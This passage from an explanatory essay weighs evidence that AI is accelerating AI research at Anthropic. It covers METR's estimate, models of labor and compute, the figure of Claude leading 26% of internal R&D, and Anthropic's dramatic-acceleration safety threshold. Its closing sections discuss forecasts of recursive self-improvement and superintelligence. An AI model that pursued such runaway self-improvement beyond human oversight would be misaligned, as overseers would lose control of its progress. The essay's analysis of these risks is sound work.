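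METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. One model he uses makes software progress proportional to

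labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With fixed research compute, doubling the rate of progress would take about 3.5 times as much labor. If research compute also doubled, twice the labor would be enough. Tadepalli's calculation relies on Anthropic's incentives, which are weaker evidence than a record of its spending. Whether research compute grows still matters for forecasts, because a company can speed up its AI researchers by improving software, but it can't keep doubling its research compute without getting more chips or diverting them from other uses.

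### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double the pace of AI progress, because progress depends on more than labor. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backward from METR's estimate to find how much faster researchers would have to be.

If training compute grows at its old rate, better algorithms must supply all the extra progress, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labor and experiments. If these are equally important and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, labor has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for that, Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that labor has to increase ten times.

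Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits Cotra's estimate surprisingly well. But such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

Kwa (2026) estimated the speedup from the amount of code produced at Anthropic, where contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed.

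Estimates of how much research labor must increase to double the pace of progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the increase at about five times, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implied about 40. A genuine 12-fold speed-up in labor would more than double the pace of progress if Redwood is right, but far less than double it if the figure is 40. The disagreement is largely about how much experiments limit progress, since added labor has less effect when progress depends heavily on them.

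### How much of the work does Claude lead?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes regularly measuring how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power, so that the public can follow progress inside these companies. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

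IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs no human involvement. No category reached level 5, but more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI.

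The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how sudden the change was. If many kinds of work were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to level 4. Claude models also judged Claude's contribution, and Anthropic hasn't published the task list or the individual ratings that outsiders would need to check the result.

The figure doesn't translate directly into a speed-up either. If Claude completed 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because people have to check Claude's work.

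### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra explains has two conditions. First, the company must see, or expect to see, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from growth in computing power or other resources.

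In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in the private version of the document that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. The measurements are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much.

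In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. In a November 10 amendment, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expected acceleration counts. The amendment is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic expects, but it doesn't confirm that AI has already doubled the pace of progress.

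### Will the acceleration continue?

The pace of AI progress can double without an intelligence explosion. If the pace then stays constant, three years bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate, but if it doubles again each year, they bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. The first year looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell from METR's estimate alone which is happening.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers METR's central finding significant despite its limitations, and notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to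 further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that the speed-up will continue, but bottlenecks may be hard to see before a company reaches them.

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence. Earlier that year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI would equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had recently progressed in mathematics.

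Erdil, who co-authored the chess estimate of r, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, more than a decade away.

AI's results in mathematics are evidence about AI research only to the extent that the two fields are similar. A computer can check a proof, and it can measure whether a new algorithm trains a model faster. Judging whether a research direction will prove important in three years is much harder. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. METR's finding is consistent with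 this, since it concerns well-specified tasks.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They could be right even if Patel is right about AI researchers, because a hospital may take years to adopt a system that took months to develop.

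AI's weakness at open-ended work would prevent a major speed-up only if such work made up a large part of AI research. If people still had to do a tenth of the tasks, the maximum speed-up would be tenfold at worst, as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm. Reaching that maximum would require abundant AI labor and enough computing power for the experiments.
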